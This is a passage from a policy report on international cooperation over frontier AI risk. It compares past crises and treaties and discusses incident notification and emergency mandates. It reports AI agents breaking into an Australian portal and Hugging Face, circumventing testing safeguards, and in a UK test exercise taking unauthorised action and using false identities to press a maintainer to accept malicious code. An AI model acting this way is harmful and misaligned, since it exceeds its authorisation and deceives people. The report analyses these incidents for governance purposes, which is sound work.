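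Grundy and Sadler want a separate plan that, before a crisis, introduces officials to AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts and establishes who can authorise which response. The plan would include lines of communication to foreign governments, above all the American one, and national exercises to test the arrangements. They also want Australia to review its law on critical infrastructure, which doesn't treat the computers that run frontier AI as a distinct source of risk.

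The plan's main limitation is that Australia controls only some of the possible responses. It can isolate its own systems and give orders to data centres on its territory, but if the model runs in the United States, only the developer or the US government can restrict access to it, change its settings or pause it. An Australian official would have to ask for help, and Grundy and Sadler's proposal would at least ensure that the official knew whom to contact.

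### What poorer countries want

Poorer countries have the same exposure and fewer ways to reduce it. They can't afford a frontier programme, and few have a market large enough to influence a developer. When governments sent their views to the UN's Global Dialogue, they gave help with developing and using AI a higher priority than safety.

The leaders who signed the September statement, including those of Kenya and South Africa, tried to accommodate this by promising to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and by asking for scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, want a more inclusive global dialogue. They point out that data centres are depleting water in drought-affected regions and that such harms often fall hardest on the most vulnerable people.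 The proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* goes further and treats fair sharing of the income from AI as a task for international cooperation.

Safety measures can make access worse. Releasing a model first to trusted partners is a sensible precaution, but those partners are mostly large organisations in rich countries. When the US government relaxed the June order, it did so for American organisations first. A bank in Nairobi may have to wait for the best defensive tools while attackers elsewhere already have similar tools. Poorer countries could reasonably see mandatory testing as another delay unless they got something in return.

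The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Støre used as a comparison, inspects its members but also helps them use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. An AI agency could similarly offer its members computing time, training and help with testing. The September signatories could pay for some of this, but they can't guarantee access to frontier models because they control hardly any.

### Acting without the United States and China

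A sceptic can say that the September statement mainly shows which countries did not sign it. Its 20 signatories host almost none of the frontier AI companies, and Trump rejected global controls the day after they published it. Even if all 20 adopted strict limits on development, American and Chinese laboratories would produce the most capable models on the same schedule as before.

That objection is decisive for limits and most of containment, but weaker for incident notification. American companies hold the information that Australia lacked in June, and they can share it without their government signing anything. Of the four American companies that disclosed intrusions by their agents in 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris declaration.

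A voluntary promise from half of the companies is a poor substitute for a binding rule, which the same group of countries could write. Australia plans a reporting law for 2027, and the EU already has one. If they and the other signatories agreed on a single definition of an incident and a single deadline, and made both a condition of selling in their markets, Google and Meta would have to comply too. Neither the United States nor China would need to sign. To cover models that companies never release, the rule would have to apply to the developer as a whole, which the EU's AI Act mostly doesn't do.

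Washington could still obstruct such a group. Its June order barred foreign nationals from using two models, so for 19 days no British or French evaluator could have tested them, whatever Anthropic had promised. The government might use similar powers to stop companies from giving foreign regulators technical details about an incident. Bessent's presence at the Paris meeting suggests the administration is willing to let the effort proceed for now.

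## Whether cooperation needs a disaster first

The governments that signed the Paris Call in November were reacting to AI incidents that had done little lasting damage, and they promised nothing binding. Some analysts expect governments to agree to more only after a much worse incident. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued for this view in detail in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House in March, three months before the Medicare breach.

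Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding coordination is close to impossible for now because nobody with the power to bring it about wants it enough. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so an international agreement offers it little. China can't accept terms that would let outsiders examine its model weights and training. Middle powers want access to AI more than they want strict rules. Regulators are also short of money. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which they say is less than major private labs spend in a week.

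A crisis could break the international deadlock over AI preparedness by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. The opportunity would be short, and the result would depend on what governments had prepared. Proponents of preparing for a crisis don't want one, and they describe their approach as "explicitly second-best" to agreeing in advance.

### From a crisis to an agreement

The process starts with what political scientists call a focusing event, a rare shock that holds public attention. Somebody then has to persuade governments that it is a threat to all of them rather than one company's mistake. A few officials or experts temporarily gain enough authority to get past the people who would normally block a decision. They have no time to build new institutions, so they use existing ones. Finally, enough of those involved must still want the new rules after public attention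 has moved on, or lobbying will gradually weaken the rules.

In Putnam's terms, a crisis can enlarge a country's win-set. In the earlier example, the foreign government would sign nothing weaker than a 4, and the strictest treaty that could win two thirds of the Senate was a 3. A crisis that persuaded enough senators to accept a 4 would make a deal possible. But if the crisis had harmed the foreign government's own citizens, that government might insist on a 6, which the Senate would still reject.

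Chatham House examines three crises. The table adds some dates and earlier institutions.

| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What governments agreed afterwards | Time taken | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, the Financial Stability Forum, the G20, two earlier sets of Basel rules for banks | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules | Under 7 months from the fall of Lehman Brothers for the Board; 27 months for the main Basel III text and 9 years for the rest | Poorer countries had little say |
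| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | A new British cyber security centre; a voluntary UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure | Almost nothing internationally; Britain centralised its own response | The attack was largely over in a day | No international body had the authority to act |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) and its International Health Regulations | Amended regulations and a Pandemic Agreement | Over 4 years and over 5 years from the declaration of an emergency | Countries competed for vaccines and argued over the origin of the virus |

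The 2008 financial crisis is the best evidence that cooperation needs a disaster first. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets, and banks were failing in all the major economies at once. Central bankers already knew one another and understood how the crisis was spreading. Within a month of Lehman's collapse, six central banks cut interest rates on the same day. One lasting change is a scoring system for the world's most important banks. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital.

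Chatham House concludes that crises produce less cooperation when countries can blame someone in particular. But in the 2008 financial crisis, many governments blamed American banks and regulators and still worked with Washington. Each had failing banks of its own to rescue, so shared losses may matter more than whether there is someone to blame.

WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. In one day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web domain. Chatham House credits the quick response to informal contacts between companies and officials, and thinks the attack helped clarify that hospitals are off limits. But UN talks on how states should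 behave in cyberspace collapsed the next month. An accident with an AI agent would probably look more like WannaCry than like a banking crisis, which makes it seem less likely that a treaty would follow.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 had the scale and urgency that are supposed to make countries cooperate. The official death toll is above 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but no country can sign it yet because an annex is missing.

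The annex would set up a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic data in return for a share of the resulting vaccines and treatments. Richer countries want the samples quickly but have resisted making companies sign enforceable contracts (Hindustan Times, *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*). Poorer countries fear they would hand over the data and get no guarantee of vaccines. In the spring of 2026, negotiators asked for up to another year (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026), and WHO was soon dealing with a new Ebola outbreak. In November, members repeated their aim of finishing the annex for the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and the United States has left WHO.

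By then more than seven years will have passed since WHO declared the emergency. One of the agreement's architects has warned that delay could endanger it (Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026)). But a few delegations at the September talks saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026)). Their caution has some merit, since a poor agreement could last for decades. It is also what one would expect once the urgency has passed.

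An AI agreement could stall over a similar exchange, and poorer countries would have less to offer in it. In a pandemic they may hold samples everyone needs, whereas a few rich countries and China hold both the dangerous AI models and the best defences against them.

### The ozone treaty came before the worst harm

Wilkinson and colleagues' three cases are all crises, so they can show why some responses work better than others but not whether cooperation needs a crisis. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a good test because governments signed it before the worst harm occurred.

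Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could thin the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments had seen this alarming warning sign but no mass casualties when they signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two weeks before an American-led expedition announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the hole.

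The United States had good reason to go first. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. American producers expected regulation at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same limits.

Other countries joined partly because of a trade rule. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and later they could not export CFCs to them either. The example of the ten countries that each paid 6 for a shared safety measure shows why this works. A country got back only 1 from its own payment, so it saved 5 by staying out. Suppose trade in the restricted goods is worth 1.5 per partner, and members trade only with each other. Once seven countries have joined, an eighth has seven trading partners if it joins and two if it stays out, so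 joining adds 7.5 in trade. That is more than the 5 it would save by staying out, so it joins, and so do the last two. With only six members, joining would add 4.5, so the next country stays out.

The agreement therefore could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

Financial help brought in countries that might not have joined because of the trade rule alone. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay their added costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the example, if a fund pays 4 of each newcomer's cost of 6, joining is worthwhile once five countries are in. The others can afford this because they gain 9 in benefits from each newcomer.

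Some of the same conditions exist for AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for common rules, much as the CFC producers did. But the US government doesn't believe that the benefits of restraint would outweigh the drawbacks, and no safer substitute offers the same advantages as a frontier model. The threat of trade restrictions is also harder to use. A customs officer can check a refrigerator for CFCs, but nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer obeyed a limit on training. Most countries that might ban non-compliant models also depend on the countries that make them.

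A trade rule would work better if it applied to chips rather than models. If the United States and its allies sold advanced chips only to countries that accepted certain safety duties, countries that couldn't make their own would have to accept the duties or go without. The United States would have to accept the same duties, though, and the threat of being cut off will have less effect on China as its own chips improve.

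### What governments did after the summer of 2026

Governments had several warnings over the summer. The agent that entered the Australian portal could write files to the server, according to Stone (2026) in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, so it could have done more damage than it did. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents a hacking exercise with internet access and some safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, they took unauthorised action against real projects or people. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and investigators found no harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

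Governments are paying more attention to AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) found that 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's high-level debate mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier. The leaders who signed the September call for control of frontier models cited systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The table shows what followed for each of the five tasks of joint preparedness.

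| Task | What governments or the UN did | What governments did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared risk assessment | The UN's scientific panel described the Hugging Face break-in | Set up a common record of incidents |
| Common testing | US agencies published voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents; six countries promised a common framework | Agree on any compulsory test |
| Incident notification | The United States and China agreed on a channel; six countries promised better alerts | Set a deadline or a shared definition |
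| Joint response | The United States and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications | Create a joint team or investigation |
| Limits on development | Twenty countries asked UN members to explore an institution that could act at capability thresholds | Adopt any limit |

The Security Council's first meeting on the safety of frontier AI, on 23 September, ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development (RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*). Three days later, just after agreeing on the incident channel with Xi, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris declaration but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up (Global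 News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

The EU even relaxed part of its law over the summer, postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The delay probably wasn't a reaction to the incidents, because the Commission had proposed it in 2025 and the duties cover uses such as recruitment, not frontier models in themselves.

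The summer's incidents were poor candidates for a turning point by the standards of the Chatham House thesis, because they didn't hurt all the major powers equally and people disagreed about what had happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, the campaigner David Krueger wanted OpenAI to stop putting lives at risk. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw it as an argument for developing AI safety in the open. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the phrase "loss of human control", because the models were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, using access it had provided (Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). These accounts suggest different remedies, from halting development to building better test environments.

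The thesis predicts that such incidents will produce nothing binding, and so far none has. But the thesis is hard to disprove, because if governments had signed a treaty in October, the break-in would have counted as a focusing event after all. The record also fits a simpler explanation, in which a modest scare is enough to produce undemanding measures but more demanding ones need something more. Governments moved furthest on notification, which requires little of them, and not at all on limits. Even the notification channel came partly from ordinary diplomacy, since Trump and Xi had agreed to restart talks on AI in May, before the break-ins.

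### When a crisis drives countries apart

A disaster could also leave governments less willing to cooperate. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. The next month China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, or a Chinese agent shut down an American one, the victim's government would want an investigation, and the other government might treat the request as an accusation.

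Secrecy is another danger. WannaCry spread so fast because its makers used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, which had known about the flaw in Microsoft's software that the tool exploited and kept it secret. An intelligence agency that learned a new technique from an AI disaster might likewise prefer to keep it secret. Other countries would then have to prepare for a repeat without knowing what had gone wrong.

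After a disaster, governments might also take over their AI companies. The atomic bomb is a precedent. The danger was clear after Hiroshima, and in June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. That August, Congress put American nuclear technology under a government monopoly and cut off most cooperation, even with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. Full nuclear cooperation with Britain did not resume until 1958.

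Nationalising AI laboratories could make some agreements easier. A government that owned its laboratories could order them to stop without persuading shareholders, and merging them would leave fewer teams competing. But a state laboratory would probably do military work, which could make inspections harder to agree because foreign inspectors would need access to a defence site.

The worst disasters, such as permanently losing control of a very capable AI system, would leave no chance to cooperate afterward. To prompt cooperation, a disaster has to frighten governments but still leave them able to act, and nobody can count on one of that size.

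### Drafting treaties in advance

Chatham House recommends drafting treaties before governments are ready to sign them. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to another group of chemicals. An American-led draft had been ready for years by the time governments were willing to agree. The convention on nuclear accident notification is an even better example. Governments adopted it five months after Chernobyl, using guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

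Such a text would need a settled core that includes the main duties and the general approach to compliance. The rest should come in modules, so that governments could pick the parts that fitted the crisis, and existing bodies should enforce it where possible. Relying on existing bodies is a problem for AI because most AI drafts have no existing treaty to build on. The Kigali negotiators were adding to a treaty that already had trade rules, a fund and regular meetings. The closest equivalent for AI would be a protocol to the Council of Europe's Convention, once the Convention is in force.

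The advice to leave disputes about enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until governments approve the text is more doubtful. The Pandemic Agreement's negotiators put off their hardest dispute in much this way, and the treaty is now held up by it. Some of those disputes may be easier to settle before a crisis, when governments are less sure who will cause the next incident and who will suffer from it. That uncertainty is limited, though, because governments know that an American or Chinese company is the most likely source.

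Dario Amodei offered his proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons as an example of "narrow" agreements that every country could support (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). Governments could draft such a ban quickly because a 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons. For the same reason, the ban would change little unless it also required developers to test whether their models could help make such weapons.

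### Who would act in the first hours

A second proposal is to give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. Governments would define in advance what counts as an emergency. Declaring one would let officials demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system and contact their counterparts abroad. Courts could review the officials' actions. Britain's cyber security centre was only months old when WannaCry struck, but it could coordinate the response because people trusted its expertise.

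The US government's export-control order in June showed that it has ample power, but it had no open process for deciding whether the danger justified the order. A crisis mandate for CAISI, the American testing centre, could provide such a process, with its experts publishing their reasons once it was safe to do so. CAISI would first need a firmer legal basis, because otherwise a commerce secretary could take the role away. Even with that basis, it could not give orders to a laboratory in another country, and no other institute can either.

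Contacts between experts are the easiest preparation to make. Chatham House proposes rapid-response teams drawn from the safety institutes of allied countries, which already run joint tests and in some cases share intelligence. An OpenAI engineer who had the number of a colleague at Australia's institute could have raised the alarm with one phone call.

Allies are the easiest partners for this, but they are also the least likely to mistake one another's accidents for attacks. China does not belong to the institutes' network, so American and Chinese engineers would have to get to know each other before the first emergency call, through the new dialogue between their governments or at scientific meetings.
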